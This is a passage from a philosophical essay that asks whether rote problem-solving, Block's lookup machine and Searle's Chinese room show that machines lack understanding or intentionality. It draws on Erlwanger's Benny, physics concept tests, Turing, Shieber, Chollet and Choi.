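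Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny could now write 29/10 as 2.9, but he still gave .07 as the answer to .3 + .4. He correctly gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10. He saw no conflict between the two answers because the second sum had no decimals in it. Measuring things made him doubt his rules. He was 157.5 centimetres tall and his friend was 145.5, and he knew that their heights added up to 303 centimetres, although his rule gave 30.30.

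Erlwanger studied one boy, Benny, to criticise one teaching programme, so the case can't show how many children are like him. Benny also differs from the Euclid pupil, whose method is sound. But Benny could confidently explain his faulty procedures and apply them consistently, so if functional understanding includes the ability to explain what one knows, the explanation has to be correct.

### Physics students

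University students can calculate well and still hold mistaken beliefs about what they are calculating. In 1985 Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes published the results of a test on how objects move and why, which they had given to students at Arizona State University before and after an introductory physics course. Many students started with common-sense beliefs, such as that a moving object needs a force to keep it going, and conventional teaching changed these beliefs only slightly.

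The Force Concept Inventory, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published in 1992, turned this test into 29 multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers are common-sense mistakes. One question is about a collision between a large truck and a small car. By Newton's third law each pushes on the other equally hard, but students who can state the law often answer that the truck pushes harder. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave the test to his students, and one of them asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how they really thought about these things. Mazur later put two questions about electric circuits in one examination. Many students could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but couldn't say what would happen in a simple one when someone closed a switch.

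A National Academies volume on teaching describes the same pattern in students more generally, who may learn something for a test and go back to their old ideas outside the classroom. Unlike the Euclid pupil, who has no opinion about common divisors, the physics students have definite but false opinions about trucks. Learning the method lets them get marks without giving up those opinions.

### Ryle, Wittgenstein and Hills

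In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished drill from training. Drill teaches by repetition, as when a recruit learns to put his rifle on his shoulder or a child learns the multiplication tables. Training includes some drill, but it also uses criticism and example to develop the learner's own judgement. A soldier trained to read maps can read one he hasn't seen before. The Euclid pupil can cope with new numbers too, but only by doing the same thing to them each time, so Ryle would probably have said that she had had more drill than training.

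Ryle also argued that acting intelligently takes more than consulting rules. People can consult a rule cleverly or stupidly, so they would need another rule for consulting the first one well, and so on without end. At some point a person has to see that a rule applies without consulting another. This is a good reason to doubt that Skemp's pupils could get by on more and more rules. The regress is less of a problem for machines, because a computer doesn't consult its instructions before carrying them out.

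In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), one person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the pattern and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, which gives 41 as the next number, or noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that it was easy and carried on. Wittgenstein denied that any of these events was the understanding itself. The formula might occur to someone who doesn't know how to use it. When we say that he understands, we rely on the circumstances, such as what he has learned before and whether he goes on correctly.

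This is a problem for Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, who appeal to the experience of suddenly grasping an idea to explain why humans understand and machines don't. If Wittgenstein is right, a person can have that experience and still not understand. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco could reply that the experience is necessary but not sufficient. But they would then need a reason to think it necessary, since the person who simply carries on with 41 seems to understand the series whether or not he had the experience.

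In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and she can do both in similar cases. Hills distinguishes this from knowing why, which can come from being told. Suppose the teacher tells the Euclid pupil that the method works because each new pair of numbers has the same common divisors as the last. The pupil correctly believes this and can write it in an examination. On Hills's view, she may now know why the method works, but she doesn't understand why unless she can use the reason, for example to see that she could subtract 105 from 252 twice instead of dividing. Max Wertheimer's pupils were in a similar position, since they had memorised the proof along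 with the formula.

### Does the rote student lack intentionality?

The rote student lacks understanding, but she has intentionality. She believes the exam is on Friday and wants to pass it. She reads "252" as a number and thinks 21 is the answer to the third question. Benny had views about the answer key, the aide who marked his work, and the man who invented the rules, and he thought of 2/4 as two quarters of a dollar. These thoughts were about things without anyone else having to interpret them.

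Some of her thoughts are even about the right mathematical object. The last number left in her working is 21, which is the largest common divisor of 252 and 105, so when she thinks about that number, she is thinking about their largest common divisor. She doesn't know that the number is their largest common divisor, much as Ava didn't know that the planet she was looking at was Phosphorus.

*Artificial Intelligence in Humans* compares students to machines rather than the reverse. It complains that schools which train students to produce right answers are in effect programming them, as engineers program expert systems to imitate specialists. But it points out that students, unlike those systems, are human beings who can explain how they got their answers, and its remedy is to ask them why they took an approach and why it works. It also claims, without giving figures, that it is almost a fluke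 when someone does well in an examination because they understand the material.

The rote student supports the modest claim that some problems can be solved without understanding them, but not the general claim that problem-solving doesn't require intentionality, because she uses hers the whole time. She couldn't get answers without thinking about the figures on the page, since she has to see which number is larger, remember which remainder comes next, and notice when nothing is left over.

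### Taking the thoughts away

Someone who wants the example to show more than this can try removing her thoughts in stages to see whether the answers stay the same. First, if she neither knows nor cares that there is an examination, she can still work through the steps as long as something keeps her at it. Next, they can replace the ten digits with ten unfamiliar shapes and give her written instructions for comparing the shapes and copying them out in a new order. This would be very tedious, but she would end up with the two shapes that stand for 21. Like the operator of Turing's paper machine, she would have thoughts only about shapes and instructions. Finally, they can replace her with a computer, which will still produce 21.

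This is a much better argument than the original comparison. It shows that nobody has to think about divisors, or even about numbers, during the work, but it doesn't yet show that the work can be done without any intentionality. Each time we take a thought away, something else has to do its job. The operator must tell the shapes apart and keep her place, and in the computer the circuits do this. Searle and his critics dispute whether the circuits have intentionality of their own, and the pupil's absence doesn't settle that question.

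The argument is also easier to make about 252 and 105 than about the floor, because somebody has already read the question, seen that it is about common divisors, and typed in the two numbers before the computer starts. If we remove that person as well, the machine has to get from the description of the floor to the calculation, which is where rote students tend to fail. Researchers therefore give transfer tests to AI models too. Whatever the results, the argument is then about machines, and the example of the student no longer contributes to it.

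### Learning methods from other people

The comparison also assumes that intelligence is poorer when it gets its methods from somebody else. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, disagrees. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk he gave that discussed competitive Rubik's cube solving. When someone introduces a more advanced technique, the others take time to learn and perfect it, so the community improves in steps. Competitors who can see the cube need to take in only part of its state at a time, but they have to memorise a more complicated set of rules than those who solve it blindfolded. They also make fewer mistakes. For Krakauer, intelligence is the acquisition of rules and representations that help to solve problems, and people can acquire these from their community.

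At the same workshop, Daniel Dennett defended a more demanding view. Many animals, including insect larvae, do things well without understanding what those things are for, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for the ability to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". On this view, the pupil shows little intelligence when she works out the 21, and the floor question is the first real test of it. Krakauer answered the phrase "competence without comprehension" with "learned incomprehension". A tennis champion can think about how to win the match because she no longer has to think about how to hit the ball. Skemp had noticed the same thing in mathematics, where people who know why a rule works often use it without thinking about the reason, because it is quicker.

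Krakauer is surely right that people would get very little done if they had to work out every method themselves. Euclid's method is more than two thousand years old, and a child can learn it in a lesson. But the tennis player still knows what her strokes are for. Someone solving a cube with a memorised sequence of turns may not know why it works, but knows what a solved cube looks like and when the sequence will help. The Euclid pupil knows less than that about her method. Her teacher could tell her in a minute that it also works for floors, and she would then know about as much as the cube solver, though still not why the method works.

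## Could a harder examination expose the rote student?

An examiner who suspects that the Euclid pupil has only memorised her method can ask her about the floor. If she has prepared for floors, he can ask about boxes or bells, or why the method eventually stops, and he can choose each question based on her last answer. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that we examine machines in the same way.

### Turing's oral examination

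Turing was answering the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said the year before that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would go for other people, yet we don't usually doubt that they think. He said we use an oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

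Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, the machine says that nobody would like the comparison. The examiner then gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, in a way, and remarks that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine replies that the examiner can't be serious, because by a winter's day people mean a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

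A machine that had memorised the sonnet and a commentary on it might manage the question about scanning, but it would probably have nothing ready on Mr Pickwick. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering such questions well, Jefferson would no longer call it "an easy contrivance", such as a recording of a person reading a sonnet with a switch to turn it on at the right moments. On this view, if an examiner can ask anything and still finds no gap, we should credit the machine with understanding, as we would a person.

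Whether an examination exposes the rote student depends a lot on how hard the examiner tries. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Most people who use a chatbot are having a friendly conversation and aren't looking for gaps, but an expert who probes may find them. *Artificial Intelligence in Humans* imagines a savant who has read a dozen books a day for years and can always recall a suitable passage. Exposing him might take a long time, though most people would be exposed quickly if each question went deeper than the last.

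### Block's machine

Block imagined a machine that answers by rote but that no examiner could expose. Suppose the examination lasts an hour, and the examiner and the machine take turns typing one sentence each. Only so many sentences fit into an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large, clever team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the machine's replies consistent, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.

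They put the list on tape. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The examiner responds, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine passes every one-hour examination, including Turing's, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only selects from replies that its programmers stored in advance. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation.

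Block thinks a programmed machine could have intelligence of its own. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. He thinks the machine with the tape is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary sort, which would still be true if the tape had come together by a cosmic accident.

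Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could give the same replies to everything anyone might ever say to them, and one could be intelligent while the other was not. Block gives the example of a man who looks like a chess genius until we find out how he chooses his moves. He plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves in the other game.

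Block argues that psychologism isn't prejudiced against minds that work differently from ours. It holds only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, which leaves open that many other kinds can. His Martians, for example, might make inferences directly in the sentences of their language, whereas humans first translate the sentences into some inner code.

Block says only that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and he admits that he can't say much about what that is. He argues that he doesn't have to, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. That is fair, but it gives us little help in judging less extreme cases, such as the student who has memorised a method.

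### Answers and methods by the numbers

Suppose a student has to multiply any two numbers from 00 to 99. There are 100 possibilities for each number, so a table of all the answers has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. With twenty-digit numbers, there are 10²⁰ possibilities for each, so the table has 10⁴⁰ entries. The school method needs only the 100 products of single digits, a rule for carrying, and the ability to add up the rows, however long the numbers are.

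| Digits in each number | Entries in a table of all answers | Products the school method needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 100 |

A multiplication table covering every pair of twenty-digit numbers, stored at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would be nearly as large as Jupiter. A patient child can multiply two such numbers on a sheet of paper, using the single-digit multiplication table 400 times and doing a lot of adding.

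In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Levesque imagines a person in a room who has to add up lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One book gives the answer to every possible list, which takes 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque says that someone who uses this book isn't adding, any more than if she phoned a friend for the answers. A second book, more like a pamphlet, contains the sums of single digits and four short procedures for working along the columns. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises and follows it really is adding, even if she has never heard of addition and doesn't realise that she is doing it.

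This seems right about what she can do, though she is still a rote student. She doesn't know why the procedures work, and if she has never heard of addition, she won't know when to use them.

Block's machine has the first kind of book, which lists the answers. The example shows that correct answers aren't sufficient for intelligence if a system could have got all of them from a list. It leaves open whether they are sufficient when they come from a method, because Block's objection about matching and copying doesn't apply to a method that can produce answers nobody has stored.

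Near the end of his paper, Block tries to extend his argument beyond lookup machines. He describes a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and works out what you would type by solving the equations of physics. He thinks that when you would be doing philosophy, the computer would only be calculating the paths of particles to mimic you. But he says only that such a machine is "arguably" unintelligent, and admits that this part of his case is incomplete. So anyone who wants to use the lookup machine to argue that a real machine is unintelligent first has to show that the real machine is looking things up.

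### Thirty-seven seconds

Block reports that Dennett objected to Block's machine at a conference in 1978. The number of conversations on the tape multiplies with every sentence, so the machine would soon need more storage than could ever exist. Dennett wanted to define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without this kind of explosive growth.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long such a machine could last. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, which makes 16.7 bits a second. There are 2ᵇ possible conversations of b bits, so each extra second multiplies the size of the machine's list by about 100,000. Shieber lets the machine fill the universe and store one bit in every Planck volume, a volume so small that he calls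 the assumption a gross overestimate. This gives about 2⁶¹⁰ bits of storage, enough for 610 bits of conversation, or 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so larger, the machine would gain about half a second.

A store that large would also be useless, since a reply from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. If the store has to be small enough for light to bring the answer back during the test, the limit falls to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would run out in less than six seconds, whereas Turing had talked about five minutes of questioning.

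Block had already heard the objection that his machine was impossible. His main answer is that he was attacking a definition. If "intelligent" simply means able to give sensible replies to anything, then an unintelligent machine with that ability is a contradiction. The machine isn't a contradiction, even if it is physically impossible to build, so the definition is wrong. He also points out that Dennett's amendment concedes psychologism, because it adds a condition about what goes on inside the machine. Finally, he asks what averting the explosion means. Some version of his machine might qualify if postponing the explosion for long enough is sufficient, but if a system must avoid it altogether, people might not qualify, since our own minds may only postpone it.

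Block also thought a more modest machine might be physically possible. People in a long examination get bored, misread questions and ramble, and the machine would only have to do as well as they do. It could restrict itself to the 850 words of Basic English and fill the gaps with tricks like those of Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. This proposal looks much weaker after Shieber's calculation. Five bits a word allows only about 32 plausible choices for each next word, so a smaller vocabulary wouldn't save much. Even at half as many bits a word, the 27 seconds would only become about a minute. The tricks might well fool someone having a friendly conversation, but an aggressive questioner would expose them.

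So Block is right that the definition of intelligence must take account of what goes on inside, though Shieber is right about what an examiner could expect to meet. In a shorter article, Shieber argues that when critics say intelligence needs some condition besides good answers, we can use the test itself to find out whether that condition holds. If a machine answers freely chosen questions for an hour, we know that it isn't working from a list of conversations. We can therefore learn something about what goes on inside from a long examination.

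A harder examination tells us much less about the student with a method. She can multiply as many pairs of twenty-digit numbers as the examiner sets. The examiner has to change the kind of question to find a gap, and she may have a method for the new kind too. Suppose she had methods for everything, including choosing between methods, explaining why each one works, and noticing when one has gone wrong. She would then have functional understanding, which is the ability to do these things, and no examination could expose her, however she had acquired the methods. The examiner would still not know whether she had strong understanding, because that depends on what her thinking is like for her.

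### Dennett on comprehension

Dennett thought nothing is missing in such a case. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* he argued that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of competences. Elsewhere he used the example of a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that her father looks after ill people without knowing that doctors need training, or that somebody can pretend to be one. As she learns these things she understands her sentence better, but there is no particular day on which she starts to understand it.

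On this view the Euclid pupil understands her method a little, because she can tell when she has finished and might notice a slip in her subtraction. She will understand it better once she can use it on floors, and better still once she can say why it works.

Some competences count more towards intelligence than others. Millhouse and colleagues report that Dennett didn't think applying a single rule of thumb was enough for intelligence. Real agents face problems that no single rule can solve, so they have to choose well among many rules. Following one rule without thinking is often sensible, provided you watch for signs that it is failing and are ready to switch. The 13-year-olds who answered that the army needed "31 remainder 12" buses had a good rule for division but didn't check whether the result made sense as a number of buses.

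Block's machine is a problem for this view because it has every conversational competence. Dennett therefore needs his condition about explosive search, or something like it, to explain why the machine comprehends nothing. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco would object instead that no number of abilities adds up to a felt grasp of meaning. Dennett would deny that there is anything further to grasp. They disagree about consciousness, and asking the student more questions can't settle the matter because both sides expect the same answers from her. Competence also doesn't obviously amount to aboutness. To account for aboutness, Dennett relied on his separate view that we can credit a system with beliefs when doing so helps us predict it.

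### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because anyone can buy skill for a machine with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With most of the subscripts left out, his formula is:

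I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill the task demands and ω is a weight for how much the task matters. The sum runs over the courses of training, C, that would bring the system up to that level, and P_C is the probability of each. In the fraction at the end, GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had to begin with, and E for experience, the relevant information it picked up in training. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that could do the task well enough.

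Suppose two students both pass a test with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and each started with priors of 0.2. One needed experience of 0.05 and the other needed 0.8. The first gets 0.5/(0.2 + 0.05) = 2, and the second gets 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. They have the same marks, but on this test the first student counts as four times as intelligent.

If a teacher drills a class on the exact examination questions, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is the score, however many answers are right. The Euclid pupil also scores almost nothing for solving new pairs of numbers, because the procedure that works for her exercises also works for the examination. She would score more for solving the floor question, which she hasn't practised. Teachers set transfer tests for the same reason, and so did Chollet when he designed a set of puzzles for machines, now called ARC-AGI.

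The formula is less useful as an account of understanding. A student who needs a year and a thousand exercises to see why Euclid's method works gets a lower score than one who sees it in an afternoon, but the slower student may end up understanding it equally well. The formula scores learning, so a finished program that runs Euclid's method without learning anything gets no score. It specifies what to measure besides correct answers when assessing intelligence in the task sense, but it has no term for intentionality, or what the learner's states are about, so a system could in principle score highly whether or not its states were about anything.

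### Is having a method the same as being about something?

Kang-Sin Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, from April 2026, does try to bring intentionality in. Choi looks at the finished system instead of how it learned, and defines its "intelligence density" as:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

The density of a system is log₂N divided by C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce, none of which can be predicted from another, and C is the length in bits of its complete description. Choi puts the school method of multiplication at about 800 bits, with 700 for the products of single digits and 100 for the rules. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, and log₂ of that is about 6.6n, so the method's density is about 6.6n/800. This is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.17 for twenty-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with n. A table of all the products of twenty-digit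 numbers has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Choi gets about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a version of Block's machine that can manage conversations of 100 words.

A system "knows" a subject, in Choi's sense, if its density grows without limit as the questions get longer while its description stays the same length. This definition is useful because it makes the difference between answers and methods exact. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need more circuitry, but a short program that gives the same answers does. The rote student also knows multiplication by this definition. Choi describes a man who can add only single digits and uses a scratchpad for the rest, and says that he knows multiplication whether he memorised the procedure or reinvented it. How he acquired the procedure is a question about understanding, which Choi leaves for later work.

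Choi's equation of intentionality with F, the finite structure that generates the correct answers, has some merit. It is hard to see how a short procedure could be right about endlessly many unlisted numbers unless it somehow matched the way numbers work, which a list of answers needn't do. But intentionality has features that F doesn't explain.

A thought is about something in particular. When Euclid's method gives 21, the procedure could be about common divisors, tiles or marks on paper, and F is the same in each case. Choi says that an answer is correct only relative to a domain. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right in an arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. For Choi, meaning requires both the procedure and the domain, so something besides F has to settle what the domain is. If the people who use the procedure settle it, the aboutness is derived, and Choi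 hoped to do without the distinction between original and derived intentionality. If it depends on something else, such as how the system is connected to actual floors, then that explains the aboutness.

Mistakes are another difficulty. Benny's rule for adding decimals was short and covered any number of sums, but it gave .07 for .3 + .4. He was wrong because he was thinking about the sum of .3 and .4, which is .7. Choi's F has to produce correct answers, so either Benny's rule wasn't about decimals, or it was about some other arithmetic in which .3 + .4 is .07. Neither option allows the obvious description, that he made a mistake about decimals.

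People can also think about things for which they have no method. A woman whose friend is writing a thesis on the Atiyah–Singer theorem can wonder whether the thesis will take another year, even if she couldn't answer any question about what the theorem says. Choi might reply that the woman has a general F for ordinary conversation, which covers her friend's thesis along with everything else. That may be true, but an F that broad doesn't explain why her thought is about this theorem in particular.

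Choi expects critics to say that the paper merely redefines intelligence, and answers that there is no agreed definition to depart from. That defence is reasonable for intelligence, since Legg and Hutter found about seventy definitions, but it doesn't work for intentionality. Philosophers disagree about what has intentionality and what explains it, but they generally use the word to mean aboutness. Choi also denies that the equation is a stipulation, arguing that knowing a subject and having a short F turn out to be the same condition. But Choi defines "knowing" by how density grows, and showing that knowing in this sense goes with having an F doesn't show that either has anything to do with aboutness.

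The equation therefore redefines intentionality. Choi comes close to granting this by calling the account "a competing frame rather than a refutation" of Searle's position. Someone who doubts that a program for Euclid's method is about anything can agree with Choi on every fact about how the program works and still doubt that it is about anything.

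## Can a whole system understand when the part that follows the rules does not?

Someone who can't read Chinese could pass an examination in Chinese with good enough rules for handling the symbols. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself doing this. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing that means nothing to him. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third, with rules about which symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.

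Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. If you ask a reader whether he ate it, she will say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could do the same using stored information about restaurants, and Schank said they understood the stories. In the room, Searle could answer in Chinese that the man didn't eat the hamburger, but he wouldn't need to know that the story had a hamburger in it.

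The man in Searle's Chinese room is an extreme case of the rote student, because he doesn't know even that he is answering questions, while the Euclid pupil at least knows that she is working with numbers and answering a question. His rulebook also has to contain a method, since Shieber's calculation rules out a list of conversations like the one on Block's tape.

### The argument in premises

Searle's target is "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument against it roughly like this:

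1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, gave a more general version:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
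3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The room supports premise 3 because the man has all the syntax but none of the meanings. Searle also said that premise 3 is, at one level, true by definition. If so, it doesn't need the room, but it then covers only symbols considered as shapes, and a running computer is more than that. Boden's reply starts from this difference.

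Searle denies only that running a program is enough for understanding. He doesn't deny that machines can behave intelligently, and in his example the answers are perfect. He also doesn't deny that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that think. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, because we can describe the brain as running any number of programs.

This conclusion is narrower than the machine claim, which says that machines that solve problems don't understand them. Even if running a program isn't enough for understanding, a particular machine could understand because of something else about it. Searle nevertheless concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room. This requires the further premise that nothing else about the computer could give it understanding. That may well be true, but the room doesn't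 show it. Nor does the room support the general claim, because the man in it is thinking about shapes and English instructions the whole time.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone, because the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the paper he does his working on. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly argued that a whole brain can understand English although no single neuron does.

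Searle found it hard to believe that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce a system that does. He also argued against it by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and the stored symbols, does all the working in his head, and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside the man, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, just as a rote student doesn't understand the method he has memorised.

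Searle infers that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does. Jack Copeland replied that a part of a person can do something that the person can't. On his account, modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, but most of us couldn't solve one if we tried. Ned Block and David Cole compared the man who has memorised the rulebook to someone with multiple personalities, one of whom speaks only English and another only Chinese.

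Searle expected something like this. He answered that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding was that its answers were right, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. By that standard, he thought, his stomach might understand things too, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

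The comparison with a stomach looks unfair, because a stomach can't answer questions about whether a customer ate his hamburger. But for Searle, the Chinese symbols are answers only because people outside read them that way. The man inside could decide that they stood for chess moves, and a woman looking in through the window could read them as stock-market predictions. Such readings are easy to imagine for a few symbols, but it would be far harder to find one on which the replies to every possible question also made a sensible game of chess. That difficulty would show only that one reading fits better than the others, and a defender of the systems reply would still have to explain why fitting well is enough for meaning.

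Searle assumes, without showing it, that the Chinese part knows no more than the man does, which is only that one squiggle follows another. His example of the memorised rulebook shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which defenders of the systems reply already accepted, but it leaves open whether anything else does.

### Could the program create someone else?

In Searle's 1990 version, somebody outside asks him for his favourite colour. He hands back symbols meaning that he likes blue best and also likes green a lot. This isn't his own opinion, and he would have handed back the same symbols if he had preferred red. Cole suggests other questions, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers could give a different height and breakfast from Searle's, so if anyone understands the conversation, it seems to be someone other than Searle.

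According to the virtual mind reply, running the program may create a subject that understands, distinct from both the man and the whole system. One games console can run two characters with different abilities. Similarly, Cole argues, one program might answer questions in Chinese and in Korean as if it were two people, each of whom denied knowing the other's language. Since the two would have incompatible beliefs, neither could be the system that ran them both.

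Memorising the rulebook doesn't answer this reply, which doesn't require the man or the system to be the one who understands. Tim Maudlin, who discussed the reply in 1989, thought that Searle hadn't dealt with it adequately. The physicist Roger Penrose objected that it was very implausible for a person's carrying out a procedure to produce a disembodied understanding that didn't affect that person's own consciousness. Penrose is right that the idea is odd, but its oddness isn't much of an argument against it.

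Block's machine gives a better reason for caution. Its programmers wrote the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would have given, so it would answer questions about her favourite colour or her breakfast as she would. But the machine only looks up stored sentences. Answers can therefore fit a consistent character without anyone in the machine understanding them. The virtual mind reply shows that Searle can't infer from his own ignorance of Chinese that nobody understands it, but it gives no reason to think that somebody does.

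### Does anything in the rote student understand?

If the Euclid pupil doesn't understand her method, the systems reply would have us ask whether the pupil and her method together understand it, and the virtual mind reply would have us ask whether the method creates a second subject that does. Neither suggestion is at all tempting here, because the method is short enough for us to inspect every step, and all it does is produce a third number from two given ones. Following it doesn't produce an explanation of why 21 divides both 252 and 105, or show that a question about floor tiles calls for the method. So nothing in the method has functional understanding, and its output gives us no reason to suspect a second subject.

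Dada argues in *The Chinese Room Fallacy and Eliminative Materialism* that rote and understanding differ only in degree, because human understanding is built from layers of memorised material. A psychologist may memorise a statistical formula without being able to derive it, and we still call her an expert, but she presumably knows which data the formula suits. Dada's definition of understanding includes applying what one has memorised in new contexts, so the Euclid pupil lacks part of understanding by that definition too.

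Searle's rulebook can handle the questions that defeat the short method. Suppose a woman who knows no Chinese and no number theory memorises a rulebook for an oral examination in Chinese on Euclid's method. When the examiner asks why the method has to stop, she writes characters that mean the remainders are whole numbers, keep getting smaller and can't go below zero. Her answers about floors and bells are also good. But if he then asks her in English what they have been discussing, she doesn't know that it was mathematics.

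She can't use any of this to tile her own bathroom, so she doesn't understand Euclid's method. But the explanations in Chinese are correct and respond to whatever the examiner asks. If they count as explanations, we have a good case that the system she has memorised has functional understanding. Searle would say that they are explanations only for the examiner, who can read them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports a similar exchange, in which critics pointed out that the symbols in the room are meaningful Chinese, and Searle answered that their meaning is derived from Chinese speakers and doesn't belong to the process in the room. Whether the system also has strong understanding depends on whether it is conscious, which the examiner can't tell from her answers.

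The whole system does not understand in the case of Euclid's short method, but we shouldn't conclude the same about the long rulebook. The rulebook is assumed to provide abilities that the student who memorised Euclid's method lacks.

### What intuition can tell us about a vast program

Unlike Euclid's method, a program that converses in Chinese is too large for us to picture whole. GPT-3, which is small by present standards, has 175 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce each word or part of a word. A man who did one multiplication a second without stopping would take about 5,500 years to produce the first. Searle can say that this makes no difference to what is possible in principle. But when he asks us to agree that nothing in the memorised system understands, most of us are probably imagining something far smaller, such as a man with a thick book.

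The Churchlands compared Searle's Chinese room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. He sees no light, but he would be wrong to conclude that light doesn't consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. Daniel Dennett argues that speed matters to intelligence itself, because an agent that can't keep up with a changing environment isn't intelligent in practice. Maudlin, by contrast, believes that thinking and consciousness could be extremely slow. The same seems true of understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood English.

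Cole challenges the intuition by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons know about the chemicals they receive and release, but they would wrongly find it absurd that this activity produced someone who understood English. In a 1961 Soviet short story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that this wasn't thinking. Cole's neurons would have said the same about a brain, so the protagonist's conclusion carries little weight.

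These examples are good reasons not to trust our intuitions about vast systems, but they don't show that a vast program would understand anything. Searle objected that physicists can explain how electromagnetic radiation produces light, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers and so can't produce anything. Even if he is wrong about the symbols, he is right that the cases differ, because nobody has a comparable theory of how running a program would produce understanding. Anyone who gives up the intuition therefore has little to replace it with.

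### Boden's replies

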